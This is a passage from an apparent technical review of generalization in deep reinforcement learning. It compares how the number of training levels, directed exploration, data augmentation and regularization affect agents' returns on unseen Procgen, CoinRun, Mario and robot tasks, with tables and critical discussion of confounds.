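The closest to the original experiments is a study of Super Mario Bros. by Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*. They trained PPO agents on up to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. All the agents got reward for progress and for finishing the level. The "killer" got extra reward for defeating enemies and the "collector" for coins and power-ups, while the "runner" got nothing extra. The percentages of unseen levels won were:

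| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

The earlier pattern mostly holds, with large gains up to 10,000 training levels. Beyond that, the runner plateaus, the collector keeps improving and the killer gets worse. The scoring is also more lenient than CoinRun's, because a level counts as won if the agent finishes it in any of ten attempts. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of finishing each level on any given attempt would score about 65%. Arimura and colleagues don't report scores on the training levels, so readers can't calculate a generalization gap.

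In robot control, *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) varied the number of training robots, each with a different body, from 25 to 100. With more training robots, return on new robots rose, and on sloping ground the proposed method's advantage over an older method also grew. In the toy game with layouts and colours, the benefit of ignoring colour also grew while training levels were scarce and shrank only later, so 100 robots may be too few to show a similar decline.

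### More levels also mean fewer visits to each

Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer got worse because all their agents trained for the same number of steps. With 50,000 levels, the agent plays each one less often, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them. An unlucky training run is another possible cause.

The CoinRun table has the same trade-off, since agents trained on 160 times as many levels visit each one 1/160 as often. The improvement could therefore come from seeing more levels or from having less chance to memorize each one. Few visits per level didn't hurt the agents, which did best when they saw each level only once.

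*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) separates the effect of more training locations from the effect of more data. One experiment varied the number of locations with the total amount of data fixed, and another kept the amount per location fixed. Success in new locations rose roughly as a power law with the number of training locations, but more data from the same locations made almost no difference. Keshari's Heist agents likewise gained nothing on unseen levels from longer training on the same 200 levels, though Heist was an extreme case.

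Language-model agents also benefit from variety. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) increased the number of training environments while holding the number of updates and of task-environment pairs fixed, so repetition of each environment fell by a factor of 32. Performance again followed a power law. Each environment in this study has its own states, actions and tools, so a new one adds much more variety than a new CoinRun level. Still, this result and the navigation results together make it unlikely that reduced repetition explains the whole benefit of extra levels.

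### Why the curves can't identify invariance

The CoinRun agents must have learned something that works across levels, because memorizing whole levels can't explain their scores. After training on 16,000 levels, about 0.0004% of the possible seeds, the deeper network completed 98% of unseen levels.

Extra levels could close the gap by teaching invariance. With 16,000 levels, the same backdrop appears behind many layouts and no longer identifies any one of them, so training gives the agent less reason to pay attention to it. But a larger training set also makes it more likely that each new chasm resembles one the agent has practised on. Adding levels has both effects at once, and both raise return on unseen levels.

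The toy game shows why we can't tell from the curve's shape whether an agent has learned an invariance. The share of test levels covered was $1-(1-p)^N$, which is very close to $1-e^{-pN}$ for small $p$. Ignoring colour makes $p$ ten times larger, which moves the curve to the left on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. Making the game ten times less varied has the same effect. Someone who saw only one curve could not tell an invariant agent in a varied game from a memorizing agent in a less varied one.

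Varying one factor at a time can show which kinds of variety help, but not why they help. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared robots trained on one object in eight scenes with robots trained on eight objects in one scene each. Training on more scenes gave a 6.6-point advantage in unseen scenes, and training on more objects gave a 9.4-point advantage with unseen objects. So the kind of variety matters as well as the number of tasks. But a robot could do better in a new scene because it has learned to ignore scenery, or because one of its eight training scenes looked similar.

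## Is it the number of levels or the variety of experience that counts?

Two agents can train on the same 500 levels and have very different experience, because each agent's actions determine which parts of a level it sees. An agent that wanders off its usual route collects a wider range of observations than one that takes the same route every time. A method can therefore increase training diversity even when the number of levels is fixed.

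### Random actions in CoinRun

For their 2019 paper, Cobbe and colleagues compared several ways of reducing overfitting on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Two of them made the agent's behaviour more random. In the first, a random action replaced the agent's own choice with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. In the second, they raised PPO's entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. The entropy of a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is

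$$H(\pi, s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. The baseline agent already had a small entropy bonus, so this experiment only strengthened it.

Both changes improved play on unseen levels by about the same amount. Each helped more than a penalty on large weights, dropout, batch normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network) or an augmentation that covers random rectangles of the image with random colours. The paper presents the results as curves averaged over three runs, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. The agents with extra randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty. The dropout agents trained for just as long, so training time can't explain the advantage over dropout.

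One explanation is that random actions add variety. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and a level takes 50 steps, at least one random action occurs in $1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$ of attempts. A badly timed jump leaves the character somewhere it wouldn't normally go, and the agent has to learn how to continue from there. But random actions also make it useless to memorize an exact sequence of button presses, and they may teach the agent caution, such as keeping away from ledges. The CoinRun result fits all three explanations.

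Randomness doesn't always help. Cobbe and colleagues expected added randomness to help less in games that are already unpredictable. They also had little success combining it with the other methods, and couldn't identify why. They cite Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), who found that agents in gridworld mazes often memorized their training levels despite random starts and "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action.

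### Exploration when there is nothing to ignore

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of experience by using an agent without a neural network. The agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid. In training, it always started in one corner and had to reach a neighbouring corner, four steps along the edge. At test time, it started in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

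The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return $Q(s, a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. The agent stored a separate number for every cell and action, so learning about one cell told it nothing directly about how a similar-looking cell should be handled. There was also no picture, and so no nuisance factor for it to ignore.

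Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One agent took a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. The other always took the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s, a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s, a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried that action in that cell, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is largest for neglected actions, so the agent keeps going back to them.

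Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. Over 100 runs, the agent with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the test start, while the one with random actions did much worse and its results varied widely. Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of $\epsilon$. The best was 0.9, which makes nine actions in ten random, but it still did far worse than the bonus, so random actions are evidently a poor way to learn about even 25 cells.

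This gain came entirely from better knowledge of cells that the agent didn't need for the training route, so invariance can't explain it. But the amount of exploration wasn't the only factor, because two other algorithms with simple exploration also beat Q-learning with random actions, though not Q-learning with the bonus. Jiang and colleagues think this is because those algorithms update their estimates along a whole episode at once, so a reward affects the estimates for rarely visited cells sooner.

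### Directed exploration in Procgen

To use the same idea with images, Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). It works as follows:

1. A network with five output heads predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action, instead of a single average.
2. Disagreement between the heads measures how much the agent could still learn about an action. The algorithm separates this from spread that more data can't remove, such as when two levels look alike on screen but lead to different returns.
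3. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for disagreement.
4. The 64 parallel copies of the game use bonuses of different sizes, so some of them keep exploring late in training.

On the standard 200 easy levels, EDE's median normalized return on unseen levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on, which explores with random actions. The disagreement bonus on its own helped more than varying the amount of exploration between copies, and the combination was best. Some of the average returns, with PPO for comparison, were:

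| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, unseen levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In BigFish, EDE raised return by 18.4 on unseen levels and 18.3 on training levels, so the generalization gap hardly changed. The agent had mostly become better at the game. BigFish is also the only game on which Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE's settings. In Climber, EDE gained 3.1 on training levels but only 0.1 on unseen ones, and in Miner it barely learned to play.

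EDE differs from PPO in much more than exploration, so the table doesn't isolate what exploration contributed. The comparison with QR-DQN is fairer, and EDE did better or about as well in every game. But that comparison doesn't show whether exploration taught the agent things that are useful only on other levels or just helped it master the training levels sooner. Jiang and colleagues discuss the second possibility and note that both could be true. They compared seven published methods and found that in many Procgen games, the methods with higher training returns also had higher returns on unseen levels.

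Their results on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, suggest that faster learning is at least part of the answer. With unlimited levels there is no gap to close, yet EDE's exploration raised the score of a standard algorithm from 4.3% to 11.7%. (Jiang and colleagues also made a few smaller changes to the algorithm, so exploration may not deserve all the credit.)

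### Breaking a false pattern without new levels

Another limitation of the grid experiment is that the agent could have walked to the test start during training, whereas a CoinRun agent can't walk from one level into another. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, therefore distinguish reachable states, which some policy could encounter on the training levels, from unreachable ones. More exploration obviously helps with reachable states, but they asked whether it also helps on levels made up entirely of unreachable states.

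They built a small game to show how it could. The agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting end and background colour. With four positions and four colours, there are 16 possible situations, but an agent that always plays perfectly sees only four of them. In those four, the colour alone determines the best action, so an agent might learn, say, that a blue background means "move left".

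If the agent explores, it moves between the ends of the cross and sees every position in every colour. Each colour then appears with all four best actions, so the agent can only use position to choose between them. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents both ways and tested them on a white background, which no training level had. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO solved its training levels perfectly but failed to generalize to white, while PPO with added exploration did.

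Both agents trained on four levels. Neither had seen white in training, so the exploring agent's success is good evidence that it had learned to ignore colour. Here, more varied experience produced the invariance. Exploration could do this because the false pattern held only along the best routes. If every state in a level had shared the pattern, exploring that level more thoroughly wouldn't have broken it.

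### More exploration is not always better

Exploration can also add many wrong targets to the training data. The Q-learning target above relies on the estimated return of the best action in the next state, and that estimate may be badly wrong if the agent has hardly tried the action. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that a network may fit such targets by learning new false patterns, such as a rule that applies only to one position in one colour.

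One experiment used Four Rooms, a gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal through doorways whose positions vary between levels. Adding random moves to a Q-learning agent's training data slightly improved its play on unseen levels and left its training return almost unchanged. But its value estimates became less accurate on average.

Their method, Explore-Go, is meant to add variety without this drawback. Each training episode begins with an exploration phase of random length, during which the agent ignores reward. The agent then starts a normal episode from wherever it ended up, and learns only from what happens after that point. By playing on from these unusual starting points, it finds out what its own choices lead to, which makes its estimates more accurate.

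Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 Four Rooms levels and tested them on 200 others whose combinations of doorways and goal had not occurred in training. Explore-Go improved return on the test levels for both Q-learning and PPO. With PPO, return on the training levels fell, so better mastery of those levels can't explain the improvement. In a first-person maze built on the game Doom, training returns were similar with and without Explore-Go, but return on unseen levels was significantly higher with it. All of these comparisons include exploration steps in the step count, so the Explore-Go agents learned from less data than the agents without it.

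Weltevrede and colleagues also tested an agent that used one part of EDE, which keeps the agent exploring in some copies of the game throughout training. This agent covered a larger share of the possible states and actions than the Explore-Go agent, but it did worse on unseen levels and had less accurate estimates. Strengthening the ordinary exploration bonus had a similar effect. So more varied data doesn't guarantee better generalization. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that accuracy made the difference, and most of their tasks involve reaching a location.

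Explore-Go arguably does add levels, since the starting position is part of the context in Four Rooms. Weltevrede and colleagues describe it as artificially increasing the number of training contexts. But the number of seeds stays at 200, and most papers count seeds. A level-count curve can therefore hide large differences in how many distinct problems the agents practised on.

### When the agent can't be sure which game it is playing

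Extra randomness might also help for a reason unrelated to invariance or diversity. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that an agent trained on few levels is bound to be uncertain about new ones and should act differently because of this uncertainty.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would succeed 15 percentage points more often in new zoos, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo. With enough training zoos, the robot might read more than 95% of new maps correctly, which would make the map the better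 strategy in new zoos too.

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game with the same problem. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and keeps guessing its label until it guesses correctly, losing one point for each wrong guess. A standard Q-learning agent always made the same guess for the same picture, so if its first guess was wrong, it never got the answer.

For example, suppose there are ten labels, the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, and the game stops after 100 wrong guesses. The agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses 10 points per picture on average. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the loss to about 1 point, and trying the remaining labels in random order reduces it to 0.5. All three agents recognize pictures equally well and lose nothing on the training pictures, so they differ only in what they do after a mistake.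 In the experiment, the standard agent also did worse on new pictures than versions that guessed randomly or by elimination after a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that determines what will happen. Let $D$ be the evidence from the training levels, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)$ the probability that the true game is $\mathcal{M}$ given that evidence. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws a game from this distribution without revealing which one. If the initial beliefs about possible games were right, the expected test return of a policy $\pi$ is

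$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid D)}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in game $\mathcal{M}$. The best policy for new levels maximizes this average over all the games that the agent can't rule out. It may have to act randomly or remember its failed attempts, even if the screen shows everything a fully informed player would need.

This offers another explanation for the CoinRun results. Ghosh and colleagues note that injecting noise into training effectively makes the problem partially observable, and suggest that this may be why such methods generalize well. An agent trained with a high entropy bonus is also less likely to repeat the same failed jump forever. Keshari's Miner agents show how much random action choice can matter. They scored far higher with sampled actions than with the most probable ones, even though both tests used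 the same trained networks, with the same training experience and sensitivity to nuisance factors.

Jiang and colleagues tested a related explanation by telling a Q-learning agent which training level it was on, but its training return didn't improve. They conclude that not knowing the level may not be the main obstacle during training. This doesn't contradict Ghosh and colleagues' argument, which concerns new levels, where such a label would be no use to an agent. Ghosh and colleagues also developed an algorithm that trains an ensemble of policies to approximate the best policy for the epistemic POMDP, and they report significant gains on several Procgen games. An ensemble can help in other ways, such as by averaging out errors, so we can't tell from these gains how much hedging contributes.

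### Unlimited levels from the wrong generator

A generator can produce endless levels without covering what is in the test. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a new generated level in every episode, then tested them on other generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game. Their generators could produce between roughly $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels, depending on difficulty.

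The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum. For each game, the scores come from the training method that did best on hard generated levels. In Zelda and Frogs, that method adjusted the difficulty to the agent's progress, while in the other two games every training level had maximum difficulty.

| Game | Hard generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 64% |
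| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The Solarfox agent, from a single training run, did equally well on generated and human-designed levels. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the human-designed ones.

Zelda offers a comparison between training on a few relevant levels and training on an unlimited number of less relevant ones. After 60 million steps, agents trained on four human-designed levels averaged 1.91 points on the fifth. Agents trained on generated levels averaged at most 0.96 there, and random play scored 0.18. On hard generated levels, the agents trained on four levels scored 2.37 points, while the best of the others scored 4.28. The comparison uses only one human-designed test level, so it may not hold for others, but it shows that the kind of level can matter more than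 the number.

Justesen and colleagues tried to measure how much the human-designed levels differed from the generated ones by compressing each level's layout to two numbers and plotting them. In Frogs, one human-designed level was a distant outlier because it had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a group of generated levels, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why agents failed on those as well. In Zelda, the human-designed levels fell in the same cluster as the generated ones, yet agents scored less than half as well on them. Two numbers per level probably miss much of what affects an agent's performance.

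These results provide little evidence about invariance, because the human-designed levels differ in layout, which can change the best action. A policy that ignored every nuisance factor could still fail if it had never learned what to do when a level starts in a river.

### Variety when the amount of data stays the same

The navigation and language-agent experiments described earlier favour variety over volume. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, propose a similar test for data collected by people. They hypothesize that, with the number of training samples fixed, a robot will succeed more often at unfamiliar tasks if the samples involve more contributors, environments and objects. They also predict that samples from new contributors will help more than the same number from existing ones. They plan to train robots on subsets of equal size but different variety,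 then test them with new objects, environments, tasks, and combinations of task and environment.

They have not yet run this test. They cite earlier work on robots that learn from demonstrations as support, in which generalization followed a power law in the number of environments and objects. They are also developing the robot and the data platform that their argument favours, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

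New contributors may also bring less accurate data. Felix and Yanase cite evidence that robots trained on demonstrations from people of mixed skill do much worse than robots trained only on demonstrations from skilled people. This resembles the problem with exploration in Four Rooms, where more varied data came with less accurate targets. Felix and Yanase would keep the imperfect demonstrations but give them less weight. If the robots then improved, researchers would need to vary contributors, environments and objects separately to find out which kind of variety had helped.

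## Do gains from augmentation and regularization shrink as levels are added?

Exploration makes training more varied by taking the agent to new parts of its existing levels, and augmentation does so by altering the images it sees. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, note that augmentation works only on the finished image and has no access to the simulator's internal settings. A cropping program can shift a CoinRun image, but it can't build a new level with a wider chasm. Ma and colleagues also distinguish two assumptions behind augmentation. One is that the best action stays the same after the alteration, which helps an agent learn from less data. The other is that the altered images add useful variety, which helps narrow the generalization gap.

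If augmentation makes up for missing levels, it should help less when the agent already has many real ones. The published results are mixed, and the answer depends partly on whether the gain is measured in return or in the number of extra training levels that would produce the same improvement. As training levels are added, the gain in return can shrink even while the equivalent number of extra levels grows.

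### Eight augmentations on 100 and 200 levels

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested eight augmentations on three Procgen games. Its method, RAD, alters the images PPO learns from but not the algorithm itself. Agents trained for 20 million steps on 100 or 200 easy levels, then played levels from the full distribution. The table gives their average test returns over three runs.

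| Training method | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 | StarPilot, 100 | StarPilot, 200 | Jumper, 100 | Jumper, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Cutout-colour | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Colour jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
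| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Grayscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Rotation | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Crop keeps a random part of the image. Cutout covers a small patch with black, and cutout-colour covers it with a random colour. Colour jitter changes the colours directly, while random convolution changes them by passing the image through a network layer with random weights. Flip mirrors the image from left to right, and rotation turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees.

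In BigFish, crop raised return by 3.5 points with 100 training levels and by 2.4 with 200. In StarPilot, cutout-colour raised it by 4.4 and 4.2 points. In both games, the best augmentation trained on 100 levels outperformed plain PPO trained on 200. Laskin and colleagues conclude that augmentation can improve generalization more than adding levels does.

In Jumper, where the agent searches a map for a carrot, colour jitter gained 0.9 points with 100 levels. With 200 levels, all eight augmentations scored below plain PPO. Laskin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the game's changing map layouts and suspect that the agent needs memory. Training on altered images of familiar maps doesn't teach the agent to search unfamiliar ones.

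Each of these gains comes from the best of eight augmentations, and picking the best from only three runs per method exaggerates the benefit. With 100 levels, 10 of the 24 combinations of game and augmentation scored below plain PPO. With 200 levels, 17 did, which suggests that gains shrink as levels are added, but not in every game. In BigFish, the average over all eight augmentations fell from slightly above PPO to 1.4 points below it. In StarPilot, the average rose from 3.5 points below PPO to about equal to it, and the gain from crop grew from 2.3 to 4.0 points.

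Some of the harm probably comes from augmentations that change which action is right. Rotating a StarPilot screen while still training the agent to press the same buttons teaches it the wrong actions, as does mirroring images in CoinRun. With 100 levels, rotation cut StarPilot return from 18.0 to 9.7.

The crop results are also in doubt because, according to *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2020), the official code for random crop cut a 64 by 64 window out of a 64 by 64 image. This returns the whole image, so the method would be the same as plain PPO. It isn't clear whether the published scores came from that version of the code. If they did, crop's gain in BigFish must have come from something other than cropping, such as luck or another difference between the programs. This problem doesn't affect the gain from cutout-colour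 in StarPilot.

The table also gives no scores on the training levels, so it can't show whether augmentation helped the agents generalize or just helped them learn the game. Laskin and colleagues found that augmentation greatly improved learning in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks where agents train and test on the same task. After 500,000 steps of learning from images, a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, scored 42 on a walking task without augmentation. With crop it scored 918, close to the 948 it reached when given the robot's exact joint positions and velocities. This test had no new levels, so the improvement can't have come from covering them.

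Laskin and colleagues then tested two parts of crop separately, hiding the border of the image and shifting the image within a larger frame. Shifting produced nearly all the benefit, and on some tasks a frame only two pixels larger in each direction was enough. This fits their view that crop mainly trains the network to tolerate shifts. With crop, the network's strongest activations also followed the outline of the robot's body more closely, but a map of activations doesn't show whether the policy would act the same if only the background changed.

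### How many levels is an augmentation worth?

To compare augmentation with real data, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, defined an exchange rate. Let $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the score after ordinary training on $x$ examples, and $f_{\text{aug}}(x)$ the score after training on the same number with augmentation. The exchange rate is

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x.$$

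The first term is the number of examples ordinary training would need to match the augmented score. Subtracting $x$ gives the number of extra examples the augmentation is worth.

The same formula works for Procgen if $x$ is the number of training levels. Laskin and colleagues give only two points on PPO's curve, however, so we need an assumption about the rest. A simple one is that PPO's return rises by the same amount with every doubling of levels. In BigFish, this gives

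$$f_{\text{ref}}(N) = 1.9 + 2.4\log_2(N/100).$$

Crop scored 5.4 with 100 levels. On this curve, PPO would need $100 \times 2^{3.5/2.4} \approx 275$ levels to do as well, so crop is worth about 175 extra levels. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Game and augmentation | Training levels | Gain in return | Levels PPO would need | Extra levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish, crop | 100 | 3.5 | 275 | 175 | 2.7 |
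| BigFish, crop | 200 | 2.4 | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
| StarPilot, cutout-colour | 100 | 4.4 | 377 | 277 | 3.8 |
| StarPilot, cutout-colour | 200 | 4.2 | 709 | 509 | 3.5 |
| Jumper, colour jitter | 100 | 0.9 | 218 | 118 | 2.2 |
| Jumper, colour jitter | 200 | −0.1 | 183 | −17 | 0.9 |

In BigFish and StarPilot, the gain in return shrinks as levels are added, but the number of extra levels needed to match it grows. This can happen because each new level adds less return than the one before. For example, doubling the number of levels takes 100 more for an agent trained on 100 and 200 more for an agent trained on 200.

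The number of extra levels matters most to someone who has to pay for new training environments, and the return matters to someone who only wants a better agent. The ratio in the last column is probably the most useful measure for the question of invariance. In the toy game, ignoring colour always helped about as much as training on ten times as many levels, even though its benefit in percentage points rose and then fell.

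The ratio falls in all three games, but the data are much too limited to conclude from this that these augmentations do something other than teach a fixed invariance. In BigFish, the gain drops from 3.5 to 2.4 points, a difference of less than twice its standard error. In StarPilot, the gain drops by only 0.2 points, far less than the scores varied between runs.

The estimates of extra levels are just as uncertain. PPO's BigFish score with 200 levels was 4.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs. If the true score were 4.8, crop would be worth 131 extra levels at 100 training levels and 115 at 200, so its value would fall instead of rising. If the true score were 3.8, crop would be worth about 260 and 375. All the BigFish and StarPilot estimates also rely on PPO's curve beyond 200 levels, where Laskin and colleagues have no data. The only firm result is that the best augmentation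 in each of these two games was worth more than 100 extra levels to an agent trained on 100.

### Standard augmentations at 500 levels

Wang and colleagues found that cutout-colour, crop and random convolution did poorly with 500 hard levels, in some games worse than plain PPO. They suggest that these methods make only small local changes to each picture, which adds little variety while making the training pictures look less like the test pictures.

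At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that augmentation stops helping once there are enough levels. But the two studies differ in many other ways:

| | Laskin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100 and 200 | 500 |
| Difficulty | Easy | Hard |
| Training steps | 20 million | 200 million |
| Games | BigFish, StarPilot, Jumper | CaveFlyer, Climber, Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper, StarPilot |
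| Parallel copies of the game | 64 | 256 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The discount alone could matter a great deal, since a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value with a discount of 0.99 and 90% with 0.999. A tenfold difference in the entropy bonus could matter too, since Cobbe and colleagues found that a stronger bonus improved generalization in CoinRun. The longer training might also have given PPO time to learn what Laskin and colleagues' agents learned sooner with the help of augmentation.

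The choice of games also matters. Wang and colleagues excluded three games with small generalization gaps and two where PPO played about as well as a random policy, then drew six of the remaining eleven at random. BigFish, where crop had helped most, wasn't among the six. They also cropped differently, enlarging each image to 75 by 75 pixels before cutting out the 64 by 64 window. They name StarPilot as a game where some of the other augmentation or regularization methods still beat PPO, so the two studies may not disagree about that game.

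The levels also differed in difficulty, and 500 hard levels may cover less of the hard version of a game than 200 easy levels cover of the easy version. Without an experiment that changes only the number of levels, we can't say whether augmentation did badly because there were more levels.

### Mixing two pictures

Wang and colleagues' own method, mixreg, did much better. It blends two observations $s_i$ and $s_j$ from the agent's recent play, and blends their training targets $y_i$ and $y_j$ in the same proportion:

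$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If the first picture has 80% of the weight and a value of 10, and the second has a value of 5, the network learns to give the blend a value of 9. Actions can't be blended, so the algorithm uses the action from the picture with more weight. It draws the weight $\lambda$ at random from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so most blends look much like one of the two originals.

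Mixreg beat PPO by a large margin when both were trained on 500 hard levels. It also improved play on unseen levels across a range of training-set sizes, and needed fewer training levels than PPO to reach the same return.

Training diversity alone doesn't explain this in every game. Blending two levels produces pictures that no single level would, but when Wang and colleagues blended the pictures without blending the targets, return in some games was no better than with PPO. In those games, the agent also needed suitable targets for the blended pictures.

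Blending the targets encourages the network's output to change gradually between pictures. To check this, Wang and colleagues sampled a million pairs of observations and divided the change in the network's internal features by the change in the picture. The largest ratio was smaller with mixreg than with PPO. A smoother network should react less to a new backdrop, but it may also react less to a new enemy, so smoothness isn't the same as invariance to nuisance factors. Moskalev and colleagues' penalty on image classifiers had a similar side effect.

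In another experiment, Wang and colleagues froze the layers that extract features from the image and retrained only the output layers on the test levels, for 60 million steps. Agents with mixreg features reached much higher returns than those with PPO features. The mixreg features were evidently more useful on new levels, though we can't tell from this which nuisance factors they ignored.

### Gains at 125, 250 and 500 levels

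A later study varied the number of levels while comparing mixreg with PPO. Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained agents on 125, 250 or 500 levels of four Procgen games. Subtracting PPO's test return from mixreg's gives the following gains:

| Game | 125 levels | 250 levels | 500 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.57 |
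| Dodgeball | 0.98 | 3.29 | 1.94 |
| FruitBot | 4.38 | 10.21 | 2.54 |
| StarPilot | 0.73 | 1.13 | 3.73 |
| Mean normalized return | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The average gain from mixreg rises and then falls as levels are added, as in the toy game, but this pattern comes entirely from Dodgeball and FruitBot. In Climber and StarPilot, the gain was still growing at 500 levels, so anyone who tested only those two games would conclude that mixreg becomes more useful with more levels.

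With 125, 250 and 500 training levels, PPO's normalized return on unseen levels was 0.03, 0.08 and 0.22, and mixreg's was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.33. Mixreg with 125 levels just beat PPO with 250, and mixreg with 250 just beat PPO with 500, so in both cases mixreg was worth slightly more than a doubling of levels. This comparison needs no extrapolation. Mixreg's gain over PPO in normalized return nearly tripled between 125 and 250 levels because PPO's return rose much more from 250 to 500 levels than from 125 to 250.

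Zhang and Guo also proposed a method that takes each observation and searches for a similar image on which the current policy does worse according to the training objective. It then replaces half the observations with these altered images but keeps the original actions and rewards. On its own, this method improved normalized return over PPO by 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. Combined with a blending step like mixreg's, it improved return by 0.06, 0.18 and 0.15. All three methods had their largest average gain at 250 levels.

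Zhang and Guo's published standard deviations measure variation over the last 100 rounds of testing, not over independent training runs, so we can't tell how often the pattern would repeat. They describe the test set as 500 levels in one place and as unlimited in another, and it isn't clear whether it could include training levels. They also use $n$ for both the number of training levels and the number of trajectories collected per training round. If $n$ is the same number in both cases, agents with fewer levels also had less data.

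### Regularization in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues ran all their CoinRun regularization experiments with 500 levels, so the results can't show whether the gains shrink as levels are added. They tried dropout with probabilities up to 0.25 and weight penalties up to $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Dropout worked best at 0.1 and the weight penalty at $10^{-4}$. Both noticeably reduced the generalization gap, though dropout had the smaller effect. Batch normalization and the random-rectangle augmentation also helped.

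Cobbe and colleagues found that combining the weight penalty, batch normalization and the augmentation worked only slightly better than using any one of them. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this, because the deeper network still failed on about a fifth of unseen levels after ordinary training on 500 levels.

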